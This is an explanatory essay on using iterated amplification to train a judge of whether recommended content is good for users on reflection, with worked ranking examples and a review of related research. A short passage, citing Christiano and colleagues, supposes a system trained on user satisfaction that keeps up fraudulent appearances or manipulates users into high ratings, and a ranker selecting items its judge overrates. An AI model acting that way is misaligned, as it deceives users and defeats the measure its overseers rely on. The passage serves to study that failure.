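# Iterated amplification for judging whether recommended content serves users

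## What does it mean for a recommendation to be good for someone on reflection?

Recommender systems are software that picks and orders items for a user from a set too large to inspect. They choose what appears in social media feeds, on Netflix's home page and next on YouTube, and they suggest songs, news and things to buy. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note that a search engine answers an explicit query, while a recommender often has none and must infer what the person wants from other evidence. On large platforms that evidence is mostly engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. These inferences affect how people spend a great deal of their time. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon counted about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017, and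 YouTube claimed more than that in 2019, though recommenders do not determine how all of those hours are spent.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes iterated amplification, a method for training AI on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. People answer each question by breaking it into smaller ones, and a model learns to predict the combined answers. For a recommender, the hard question would be whether an item is good for a particular user on reflection. The predictions would then be used to rank items, alongside predicted clicks or in place of them. Whether this would give people better feeds than the short survey questions platforms already use is an open question, and the answer depends first on what "good on reflection" means.

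### How a recommender orders a feed

A platform with millions of posts cannot examine every post each time somebody opens the app, so it chooses what to show in stages, which together take a fraction of a second. Methods that need little computation first cut the pool to a shortlist. The ranker, the part that scores items, then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the list by the totals.

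xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the published code for the main feed on X, formerly Twitter, follows this pattern. Candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a retrieval model that searches posts elsewhere on the network. A neural network adapted from the company's Grok-1 language model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the final score, by xAI's description, is a weighted combination of those predictions. The company adds that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb.

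In symbols, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on for the different reactions, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose a feed scores items by their predicted likes and replies, with a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a reply. A friend's note about her new job has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A stranger's insult about a football club has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 and ranks first. The order changes if the score includes a third prediction, the probability that the user would on reflection call the item worth seeing, with a weight of 0.5. If that probability is 60% for the note and 10% for the insult, the totals become 0.45 and 0.34, and the note ranks first. The proposal is about where this third prediction should come from, and the rest of the ranking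 system can stay as it is.

Platforms have good reasons to rely on reactions. Users supply them constantly and for free, on every item, and in the platforms' own experiments people return more often to feeds ranked by reactions than to chronological feeds.

### How human labels enter the ranking

Companies already add other signals. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) looked at cases where large platforms had changed their recommenders to promote values such as accuracy, diversity or wellbeing, and repeatedly found the same three steps.

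In the first step, identification, designers notice a bad outcome, name it and define it. Clickbait is the classic example, because early recommenders aimed for clicks and so promoted catchy titles regardless of the content behind them. The second step, operationalization, turns the concept into a labelled dataset and then, usually, a classifier, a program that sorts new items into categories. Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) gives an unusually concrete account. The company categorized tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait by asking whether the headline withheld information needed to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerated. It then built a system to detect the phrases that such headlines share. In the last step, adjustment, engineers can add the classifier's output as a further training objective, track how common clickbait is and favour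 product changes that reduce it, or move and remove items directly when the feed is served.

Before they had such classifiers, companies tried more sophisticated behavioural signals, such as how long people stayed on a page before coming back, or how many of those who clicked on a post also shared it. Stray and colleagues report, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on human labels work better, and they attribute this to more human feedback and a more flexible model. They also note that the cycle takes months if not years for each problem, and deals only with problems that the designers happen to notice. Fixing one problem can also cause another. A platform that optimises for time spent instead of clicks may get less clickbait but more compulsive use.

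Facebook replaced the vague question "Is this clickbait?" with two smaller ones that a stranger could answer from the headline and the article. Amplification would also break a question into smaller ones, but on a larger scale and starting from a much broader concept. A label for "good for this person on reflection" would cover clickbait, pointless quarrels and wasted evenings together, without a separate project for each. But it would be less clear. Two strangers can probably agree on whether a headline withholds information, but it is much less obvious that they can agree on what is good for a third person.

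### The considered judgment

A considered judgment is what a person would say about an item's value to them if they had more time and better information. This is close to what Vendrov and Nixon call the user's "extrapolated volition", which is what users would want "if they had more information and more time to deliberate", as opposed to what they want in the moment.

Suppose a man watches a forty-minute video about a celebrity trial at one in the morning. The engagement record shows forty minutes and a like. If the app immediately asks him for a rating, he gives it four stars. That rating is a survey label, a reply to one short question about an item, and it differs from engagement because he had to form an opinion to give it. Now suppose he has slept and learned that half of the video's claims were false. He might say the video was a waste of a night, or he might say that he knew it was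 trash, had had a miserable week and would watch it again. Either answer could be a considered judgment. More time lets him weigh the video against his sleep and his other plans, and better information changes his understanding of what he watched.

Measured wellbeing is a separate standard. Stray and colleagues describe wellbeing as an umbrella term for a variety of sociological measures that governments, public health bodies and researchers use. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* likens such metrics to the statistical indicators that cities and countries keep. These metrics describe how people's lives are going, and one video will hardly change them. They can therefore help a company judge a whole product, but they are hard to use for deciding which of two posts to rank first.

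A considered judgment is also different from what people claim to like. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook thought of each user as two identities, a "behavioral self" made up of clicks, likes and shares and an "aspirational self" that asks for things it then ignores. For example, many people told the company in surveys that they liked news stories more than their clicks suggested. But people can state an aspiration as hastily as they click. Someone who says in a survey that he wants more foreign news may be describing the person he would like to be, and with more thought he might admit that he already reads enough of it.

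Stray and colleagues point to arguments in AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics that all favor informed, deliberate and perhaps retrospective evaluation over immediate reaction. They also cite reports that many people watch more television than they later endorse. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and usage, giving them time to reflect on it, and then asking how well it matches their goals. This is a sensible way to collect considered judgments, but it yields one verdict on a whole month, and ranking requires a score for each item before the user has seen it. Any method can only approximate that score, which can't be observed directly because it depends on what the user would say under conditions that do not hold.

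### Why behaviour can mislead even a well-meaning platform

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give a formal reason to doubt that people's behaviour shows what they want. They describe a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The platform in their model is in a similar position. Its only goal is to make users happy, but it can observe only their behaviour.

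In the model, the user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as the person's actual ones. Each item has an average value v to system 2, and consuming it means giving up W, the value of whatever the person could have been doing instead. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q; otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it. With probability p, an item also appeals to system 1, and the user automatically moves on to the next one. System 2 can decide whether to leave only if the item doesn't appeal to system 1.

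If system 1 plays no part, a session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Longer sessions then mean happier users, and engagement is a sound guide. With system 1 in play, the user carries on for an average of p/(1 − p) items after system 2 is done, and each of those costs W and brings nothing. It follows from these definitions that:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

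average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The term in p lengthens the session and lowers its value. If v is 1.2, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, the average session is 11 items long and worth 1 to the user. A redesign that gives people more of what they really want might raise q to about 0.905, which lengthens sessions to 11.5 items and raises their value to 1.1. A redesign that makes items harder to stop at might instead raise p to 0.6, which also lengthens sessions to 11.5 items but lowers their value to 0.5. The two redesigns would look equally successful in an experiment that compared only session lengths. If p goes above two-thirds and the other values stay at their starting points, the average session has negative value. System 2 foresees this and stops opening the app, which is the "cold turkey" quitting that the model was meant to explain.

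The model shows that users' behaviour can be a misleading guide to what they want, but not how often this happens on any real platform. It also assumes that a platform should serve the user's forward-looking self. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against treating all content like chips, since some is like salad, which a host can keep refilling without harming the guests. A platform needs some evidence besides engagement to tell the two apart. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little can help, and users' considered judgments would be such evidence.

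The model also complicates collecting these judgments. Once system 2 is done, even a good item loses its value. A video worth watching at eight in the evening may be worth nothing at one in the morning, after thirty others. Judging the video on its own would miss this, so the question has to include the user's situation as well as the item.

### Values instead of preferences, and the problem of measurement

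*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to represent, even after correction. A preference ordering records that someone ranks A above B, but not why. Addiction, social pressure, a passing fad and a lifelong commitment can all produce the same ranking. Some theorists try to correct for this by asking what people would prefer under better conditions, such as full information. But the theory of preferences doesn't specify what counts as full information, so whoever makes the correction must bring in an outside view of what matters. The paper proposes representing lasting values directly, in structures it calls "thick models of value". In one method it describes, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and records what they attend to when choosing, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive. The aim is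 to get past slogans and things that people want only as a means to something else.

This objection applies directly to the definition of a considered judgment. Better information about the trial video could mean a fact-check, the name of whoever paid for it, or a list of what else the man could have watched, and each might lead him to a different verdict. Amplification doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody has to choose the subquestions, but it puts the choice in writing, where other people can dispute it. Edelman and colleagues concede that the rival approach, thick models, is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A ranker given a user's lasting values would also still need a score for each post, so somebody or something would have to turn "she cares about her friendships" into a number for a particular photograph. That step looks a lot like judging the item on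 reflection, with her values as part of the information. The two camps may be closer than they sound, and Vendrov is one of Edelman's many coauthors on the paper.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a more practical doubt in the comments on the 2019 essay, writing that they did not know what it would mean for such a system to be aligned with its users, or how to measure it. The engineer argued that people surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system is already aligned in that basic sense, but that without a measure nobody can tell whether it is improving. Another reader, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, was less sure about the comparison with random picks and proposed a minimal test of whether the user is better off because the recommender exists. Later comments included two further difficulties.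 Only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, and if a feed built on what people say they want led more of them to cancel, it is unclear whether the company should conclude that they truly wished to be rid of Netflix.

One participant thought that most companies would adopt a robust, well-validated measure of value to users, even if it slowed short-term growth somewhat. That is a guess about corporate behaviour, but it explains the appeal of amplified judgments, which could in principle be both the measure and the training signal. They would first need to be validated, which raises the engineer's question again, because a measure of considered judgment has to be checked against something better than itself.

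### Where the proposal comes from, and how far it has got

Paul Christiano, whom the 2019 commenters associated with iterated amplification, had already written about feeds in *Optimizing the news feed*, a December 2016 post on his blog The Sideways View (Christiano, 2016). The discussion that followed was about surveying users in detail on what they would prefer to see and optimizing feeds for their answers.

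The link between amplification and recommenders came up in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, where a reader asked how their approach compared with Christiano's. Vendrov replied that the two were "fully complementary", since amplification is a general scheme for aligning AI and recommenders are a field in which to try such schemes out. He wrote that using amplification on recommenders was "very much worth trying" because it would do direct good if it worked, and the experiment would shed light on the scheme as a whole. When asked whether this was the essay's research proposal, he said that the essay did not commit to a method, and that he and Nixon still had to work out which of many plausible ones to try first. Another commenter wanted recommender research to favour methods like amplification that might scale to more advanced AI, so that engineers outside the safety field would end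 up working on them. Rohin Shah, who doubted that recommenders posed a clear problem, objected among other things that a model trained on too few considered judgments could go badly wrong.

The proposal began as a few sentences in a comment thread. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to run the full scheme, in which people split the question, assistants answer the parts and a recommender's ranker learns from the result. When Vendrov and his co-authors returned to the subject in 2021, they listed informed, deliberate judgment among four directions for research, with the monthly review as their example. Later work sometimes uses similar words for something different. *R4ec* (2025) describes a recommender with a "reflection" stage, in which one language model summarizes a user's preferences and a second looks for flaws in the summary, so that the first can revise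 it or the system can discard it. This stage checks the software's own inferences without the user reconsidering anything.

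## How would iterated amplification produce that judgment?

In iterated amplification, a person still does the reflecting, but only one step at a time. The assistants that answer her smaller questions are copies of the model that learns from her combined answers, so they improve as the work goes on.

Christiano's earlier essay on Arbital, *Implementing our considered judgment*, describes the target that such training should approach. He imagines having a few days to answer a question, with the usual tools and an oracle that instantly returns his own considered judgment on any other question. If J is the oracle's answers and R(J) is the answers he reaches with its help, J counts as his considered judgment when J = R(J), meaning that further reflection would change nothing. Nobody has such an oracle, but someone with a rough version of J can use it to work out better answers, train a new version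 on those, and repeat the process.

### The algorithm

Christiano wrote *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. In their notation H is the human expert and X is the model in training. Amplifyᴴ(X) is the two working together, with H free to call on several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion Q₁ and gets the reply A₁ from a copy of X. H then asks Q₂, and after a fixed number k of subquestions writes a final answer A. The record of the session is a transcript:

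τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers questions drawn from a collection D, with X's help, and the program saves every transcript.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what H does, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what H finally answers.
3. H′ takes H's place. Together with copies of X it answers many more questions from D, and the program saves each question with its answer. This combination is Amplifyᴴ′(X).
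4. X learns to predict those answers directly from the questions, without going through the subquestions.

H′ is meant to save H time. It only has to learn to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions directly. But as X changes, so do the replies H has to work with, so H must keep providing new transcripts throughout training.

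At the start X answers at random, but H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then delegate such questions to X and take on slightly harder ones, which X learns to answer in turn. H and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them. The hope is that X ends up approximating what a huge team of copies of H would conclude.

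Iterated amplification relies on two assumptions about people. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short summary for a general audience, states them as follows. A person can identify the clear smaller parts that make up a piece of a task, and she can do very small instances of the task herself. The summary's example is defending a computer network. A person could split this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the smallest scale, she could say whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

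### What each part would be in a recommender

| Part | Role in the algorithm | In a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Q | the question to answer | "Is item i good for user u on reflection?" |
| Context | the facts that the question is about | the item, plus what the platform knows of the user and the moment |
| H | splits questions and combines replies | the user, or a rater |
| H′ | imitates H | a model of how users or raters ask and weigh |
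| Amplifyᴴ(X) | H working with copies of X | the source of amplified judgments |
| X | learns to give the answer in one step | in its final form, the distilled judge that feeds the ranker |
| D | the questions used in training | main questions about many users and items, and all their subquestions |

The context is the easiest part to adapt. A rater can't take in a year of viewing history and a long video, but H doesn't need to. H can look at small parts of the context when a subquestion requires them, while X processes the whole. In the 2018 experiments, X encoded each context once and then answered many questions about it, which sped up training by an order of magnitude. A platform might similarly encode a video once for all its viewers. The context could also include users' own statements. Vendrov and Nixon proposed letting people tell a recommender in ordinary language that they want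 to get fit or see more of their friends.

Choosing H is harder, because the algorithm has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how H combines the replies, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei note that this usually involves value judgments as well as facts. If H is the user, the values are her own, but H′ would have to learn how she weighs things from the few transcripts she is willing to produce. Paid raters would supply many more, but H′ would then learn how raters think other people should spend their time.

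H also has to know what to ask. The Arbital essay raises this as an objection to its own definition. A four-year-old who could consult her considered judgment about political economy would probably do no better than her first reaction, because she wouldn't know what to ask. Christiano adds that his own answers would be poor if he had seconds for each question instead of days. He thinks adults with enough time can ask well enough to benefit, since they know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" A rater with a minute for each video also knows to ask that, but may not have time to use the answer.

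The last choice is the collection D. Christiano's first design in the essay trained a predictor on random questions. He saw that it could be right 99.999% of the time and still be useless, because nearly all random questions are meaningless and it might fail on every real one. He proposed training it instead on the kinds of questions that actually come up, including subquestions. On a platform, if D were drawn only from what the present feed shows, X would get little training on the items that a new ranking might move to the top.

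### One question over two rounds

At one in the morning, the man from the earlier example is about to watch a forty-minute video about a celebrity trial. Suppose X has so far learned to answer only the smallest questions, by copying people's answers. These include whether the court record supports a particular claim and whether the man stopped halfway through a particular video last week.

In the first round, H works on questions of medium difficulty. To answer "How accurate is this video?", H picks out eight claims, asks X about each, learns that four are false, and answers that about half of the video is wrong. To answer "Does he value long videos at this hour?", H asks X about eight earlier nights. H′ learns both routines and, with X's help, applies them to thousands of other videos and users. X then trains on the results. X would have answered either question with nonsense before this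 round, but it can now answer both in one step, even for videos and users it did not see in training.

In the second round, H answers the main question, whether the video is good for this man on reflection. She asks X how accurate the video is and whether he values long videos at this hour, and concludes from X's answers that he would probably call it a waste of a night. Once X has trained on enough of H's answers like this one, it can answer the main question directly. The ranker would add X's probability of "yes" to its predicted likes and replies.

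Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) describe the general pattern in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. They sort tasks into levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each harder than the last. In an amplification step, the model solves tasks at one level by splitting them into tasks from the level below, and in a distillation step it learns to solve the harder tasks in a single call. In practice the levels overlap because all the processes run at once.

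Training between levels reduces the number of answers H needs. With it, H needed two replies to answer the main question about the video, instead of sixteen of the smallest answers. The difference grows quickly as questions split further. A question that splits into eight parts at each of four levels has 4,096 parts at the bottom, but answering it takes only eight calls to a model that already handles the level below. Evans and colleagues regard this as a key property of the method, since the full tree of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem and would be impractical to run.

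X learns the answers without necessarily learning the steps, and it may pick up rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. For example, it might learn that videos with a certain kind of title are usually half wrong, and never examine a claim. Skipping the steps makes X fast enough to be useful in a feed, but its score comes without reasons, and anyone who wants reasons has to run the slow version.

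Evans and colleagues also warn that distillation can fail outright. A small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, however many correct examples it sees, and in general no model can compress an exponential tree of calls into a single one. They find some encouragement in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, whose network compresses a vast search into a quick judgment that is far from perfect but still very strong. They also suggest using the slow process for hard cases. A feed has to respond in a fraction of a second, so it could do this only for items the platform examines in advance.

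### One round or many

Descriptions of amplification often run together three procedures that a platform would experience very differently.

People can do all the work in one round. A rater splits the question, other people answer the parts, the rater combines their answers, and a model learns to predict the result. Facebook's clickbait labels, which used two fixed subquestions, were close to this. Labels made this way don't depend on a machine's output, but each one takes several people's time.

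A language model can also answer the subquestions in one round. *Recursive amplification*, a tutorial from the research non-profit Ought, gives the code. At depth 0, the model answers the question directly. At depth 1, it first writes subquestions and answers them, and the program pastes these answers above the original question as background. At depth 2, the model splits the subquestions as well. In the basic version, the model answers each subquestion without seeing the question it is meant to help answer, and the tutorial leaves fixing this as an exercise. This would be a serious fault in a recommender, because the answer to "Is it too long?" depends on who is watching and when.

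The tutorial doesn't train a model at any depth, so the thousandth question takes as much work as the first. A platform could still run such a procedure on a sample of items and train a fast judge on the output once. Ought calls depth 2 and beyond "recursive amplification", which is easy to confuse with iterated amplification, in which the model is retrained on the combined answers and then helps produce the next batch. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, from imitative amplification, which repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) also uses the name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", but for a method in which a language model internalizes its own reasoning. That method is a way to make the model more capable and doesn't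 involve a person deciding what is good for anybody.

Repeating amplification is worthwhile when the parts of a question are too hard for the assistants. This was inevitable in 2018, when X started from random answers. A language model today can already summarize a video, list its claims and describe someone's habits from a viewing history, so it starts about where X was after the first round in the example. One round may well be enough for most posts. A platform could test this with little effort by giving the model the intermediate questions twice, once whole and once split into parts, and comparing both sets of answers with careful human ones. If splitting the questions doesn't improve the answers, further rounds won't help.

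There is some evidence that more splitting can do harm. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested a method in which a language model writes code to search a long text and calls itself on pieces of it. On a task that required sorting and counting nearly every entry in a text, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% unaided, 42.1% with one level of calls and 33.7% with two. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% unaided, 60.0% with one level and 55.0% with two. Splitting also took longer: on a simple search task, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds unaided and 344.5 seconds with two levels. These are single runs on 20 questions each, and Wang reports that in an early run the unaided DeepSeek found the answers but wrote them in a form that the scoring rejected, so part of its apparent gain may come from formatting. The test also concerns splitting at the time of answering, whereas in iterated amplification each training answer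 uses only one level of splitting and depth builds up through retraining. Runaway chains of calls are therefore less of a danger than errors that X learns and passes on.

Repeated training also has limits. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained for several rounds on its own solutions to small text-transformation problems, with an exact program checking every answer. Performance rose from round to round, but the gains did not accelerate, and in every training run the original model overtook the trained one when both had many attempts. Training had mostly made the model better at finding in a few tries what it could already find in many. That would be enough for a ranker, which needs a quick version of a slow judgment. But the experiment relied on a perfect checker to keep errors out of the training data, and no program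 can check what a person would think on reflection.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the full cycle on five toy problems with exact answers. One of them amounts to asking where a given card ends up after as many as 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 cards. To find the position after 20 shuffles, one can ask for the position after 10 and then ask where a card in that position goes after 10 more. In the other problems the model had to:

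- find the distance between two points in a network
- find the label attached to a branching structure from one point in it
- work out a variable defined in terms of other variables
- add up the values of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern.

A short hand-written program acted as H and split each problem by a fixed rule. When it reached a lowest-level question, such as where one shuffle sends one card, it automatically received the correct answer. X, a Transformer network, started with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to 64, whenever it predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers.

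X performed nearly as well as the ordinary network on all five problems, although it was never trained on correct answers to the hard questions. It needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because generating each training answer took between three and ten calls to X and H′. But amplification required much less input from H. The program standing in for H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per problem, while ordinary training required tens of millions of labelled examples. H′ and X produced the rest of the training material.

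This result shows that the cycle can be stable. X was learning from a changing target that it had partly created, so training could have converged on wrong answers. Errors built up somewhat with depth. X was always less accurate than the system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate than X had been one level down, because it needed several replies to all be correct. If each of three necessary replies is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 86% of the time.

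Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say their experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions humans would produce. They expect realistic tasks to require far more examples from H. Evans and colleagues point out that each toy problem splits into smaller problems of the same kind, and that the researchers trained a separate model for each toy problem. By contrast, "Is this good for him on reflection?" splits into questions about accuracy, sleep, friendship and taste, and one X would have to learn them all. Some of these never reduce to questions whose answers can be looked up. In 2019 Evans and colleagues knew of no other implementation and no published research aimed at tasks in ordinary language.

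The argument that real tasks will decompose rests on the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Expert opinion may be far from the best answer, and data on how such systems turn out arrive with a ten-year delay. A person could ask copies of X about usefulness, cost and risks, and decide how much each should count. The splitting need not be efficient, since X could learn from an answer even 10% better than its own. Judgments about a video might improve by that modest amount, but a platform could not confirm this by checking X against the truth, as the researchers did in the toy problems.

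### What happens when the ranker maximises the score

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei argue for better training signals partly with an example that is close to recommendation feeds. User-reported satisfaction is easy to measure and might be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society, but a system trained to maximise it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The example is hypothetical, but survey labels are a form of user-reported satisfaction, so a ranker optimised hard enough for them could fail in the same way.

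Amplified judgments would also become less reliable when used to rank content. In the toy experiments, X only had to predict answers, and nothing was optimized to raise them. A ranker sorts by score, so from thousands of candidates it picks those the distilled judge rates highest, including those the judge overrates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are good for a user, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the others. It then approves 18 good items and 49 bad ones. People who make videos will also learn what the judge rates highly, and if it relies on titles, they can easily raise a video's score by changing its title.

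*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* pairs imitative amplification with "intermittent oversight", in which the human working with the model also checks the model whenever the training target changes. On a platform, H and copies of X could regularly check a sample of the new ranking's top items, claim by claim, and use their verdicts to train X. Random samples of the whole pool would miss most of the items the judge overrates, because those items are rare until the ranker selects for them.

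## Which subquestions would be asked about an item, and who could answer them?

In iterated amplification, the person working with the model thinks up the subquestions as she goes. A platform would probably start from a standard list instead, because answers to the same questions are easier to compare and check. The following example uses six subquestions. The user, the video and all the numbers are fictional.

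### A statistics video at 23:40

Leila has told a video app that she wants to learn statistics and sleep earlier. At 23:40 on a Tuesday, the app could offer her a 25-minute video called "Your Doctor Is LYING About Your Test Results". Despite its sensational title, the video is a decent lesson in medical statistics that explains why most positive results for a rare disease can be false alarms. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 are ill, and a test flags 9 of them but also 89 of the 990 healthy people. Then only 9 of the 98 positive results are right, or about one in eleven.

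Four of the subquestions are about the video and two are about Leila. Each answer comes with a score from 0 to 1, where higher is always better for the viewer. A calm and honest video would therefore score near 1 on the question of whether it provokes or misleads.

| Subquestion | Sample answer | Score | Fact or value? | Who can answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Eleven of its twelve main claims hold up. The twelfth exaggerates how often doctors misread results. | 0.9 | Fact | A language model with sources to check, or a rater with time |
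| Does it deliver what the title promises? | Partly. Doctors in it make mistakes, but none of them lies. | 0.4 | Mostly fact | A language model or a rater |
| What does it teach? | How to work out the chance that a positive result is right, with two exercises. | 0.8 | The content is fact, its worth is value | A language model or a rater |
| Does it provoke or mislead? | The first two minutes blame doctors and the rest is calm. Some viewers may come away distrusting tests. | 0.6 | Both | A language model or a rater |
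| Does it serve a goal she holds? | Yes, it fits her wish to learn statistics. | 0.9 | A fact about her values | Leila; a model can guess from what she has said |
| Is it better for her now than the likely alternative? | Probably not. It would keep her up until 00:05, and on most weeknights she closes the app before midnight. | 0.3 | Both | A model can predict the alternative; only Leila can weigh it |

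The accuracy question is the most factual, but its score still involves a value judgment. Scoring a video 0.9 because eleven of its twelve claims are correct treats all twelve as equally important. If the wrong claim were one that viewers act on, such as that they can ignore a positive result, a careful checker would score the video far lower.

Whether the video provokes or misleads is two questions. A platform can survey some viewers to find out whether the video makes them angry. Whether their anger is fair depends on what the doctors did and how much blame they deserve for it.

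The questions about Leila are harder to delegate. A model can check whether a statistics lesson matches the goal she gave the app, but only she can say whether she still has that goal, or whether she meant something narrower, such as passing an exam unrelated to medicine.

What Leila would do without the video is a factual question, but nobody can observe the answer, and she may be a poor judge of it herself. The platform could estimate it by withholding late suggestions from a random half of some willing users and comparing when the two halves close the app. Whether 25 minutes of statistics are worth 25 minutes of sleep is a value judgment, and Leila's answer is final. Her answer also depends on what she compares the video with. She might prefer sleep to the video, the video to another half-hour of celebrity clips, and watching it tomorrow evening to watching it now.

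Questions about the video can't be fully separated from questions about the viewer. "What does it teach?" has the same answer for everybody, but the lesson is of little use to somebody who already knows it. Separating the questions still saves a lot of work. To decide whether to recommend the video to each of a thousand people, the app needs four answers about the video and 2,000 about the viewers.

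### Three ways to combine the answers

With a fixed rule, somebody decides in advance how to combine the six scores into one. The simplest rule is to average them. Leila's video then gets 0.65, and if the app shows anything above 0.5, she sees it. Another simple rule is to take the lowest score, because one serious fault can spoil an evening. The video then gets 0.3, and the app doesn't show it.

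People can read a fixed rule, predict its results and argue about it. But averaging these six scores gives the video's own merits two-thirds of the weight, only because four of the questions happen to be about the video and two about the viewer. Splitting "Does it provoke or mislead?" into separate questions would give the video even more weight, without anyone having decided that it should.

Learned weights come from examples. People give overall verdicts on several thousand recommendations, and a program finds the weights that best reproduce those verdicts from the six scores. One common method is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

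s = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆a₆

probability of "good" = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here a₁ to a₆ are the scores, w₁ to w₆ are the weights and b is a constant. Suppose training produces weights of 1 each for accuracy, teaching and her goals, 0.5 each for the title and provocation, and 4 for the comparison with the alternative, with b at −5. Then s is −0.7, and the video has a 33% chance of being good for Leila at 23:40. At seven the next evening, when she doesn't need to go to bed, the comparison might score 0.8. With the other five scores unchanged, s rises to 1.3 and the probability to 79%. The simple average of the scores would rise only from 0.65 to 0.73.

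These weights depend on the verdicts used to set them. If users give their verdicts the next morning, the weights will reflect what they think after a night's sleep. If a company instead picks the weights that best predict whether people open the app again the next day, it will have rebuilt an engagement score from the answers to the subquestions. A weighted sum also treats each answer separately, so it gives accuracy the same weight in a joke as in a lesson, even though inaccuracy ruins only the lesson. More flexible models can learn such exceptions, but they need more verdicts and are harder to interpret.

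The third option is to have a person read the subanswers, as the human expert does in the 2018 algorithm. She would see the answers in words as well as numbers, and might conclude that this is a good video at the wrong time and that the app should offer it tomorrow. Neither formula could produce this conclusion unless somebody had thought to also score tomorrow evening. She could also ask a seventh question, such as whether Leila has to get up early. But another reader, or the same reader on another day, might weigh the same answers differently. Nobody else can inspect her reasons unless she writes them down.

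### Who sets the weights

If the app uses a fixed rule, the product team that writes it decides what counts. If the app uses learned weights, whoever chooses the verdicts to learn from decides. A person who reads the subanswers has more freedom, but she probably works from instructions that the company wrote.

This power can affect content that nobody had in mind. Suppose the app also has an accurate investigation into negligence at a local hospital. It scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.9 for its title, 0.6 for what it teaches, 0.5 for Leila's goals and 0.6 against the alternative, but only 0.1 on provocation, because it makes people furious. Its average is 0.61, so the app can show it. If somebody triples the weight on provocation to make the feed calmer, the investigation's average falls to 0.48 and the app stops showing it, while the statistics video still passes with 0.64.

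Vendrov and Nixon warn that a system might wrongly dampen some anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. They add that an organization could use the same controls to suppress criticism of itself, and that a system able to reduce anger can also increase it. Asking separately whether the anger fits the facts would protect the hospital investigation, as long as the people answering have no stake in the hospital.

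Letting users set their own weights would spread the power, but few would do it. Vendrov and Nixon observe that Facebook already let people rank particular friends higher, and that almost nobody used such settings because they took too much effort. Users' satisfaction with controls is also a poor guide to whether the controls work. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied, and other research in which people did not notice large effects from controls that worked.

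A panel could set the weights instead. When Stray and colleagues were compiling their list of values, Partnership on AI asked about 40 of its members to choose a type of recommender, rate how important each value was for it, and then discuss the values in small groups. The members had a professional interest in the subject, and their answers refined the list but didn't produce weights. A platform could run the same exercise with ordinary users. Asking about one type of recommender at a time makes sense, since accuracy should count for more in news than in music.

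### How Google splits the question for search

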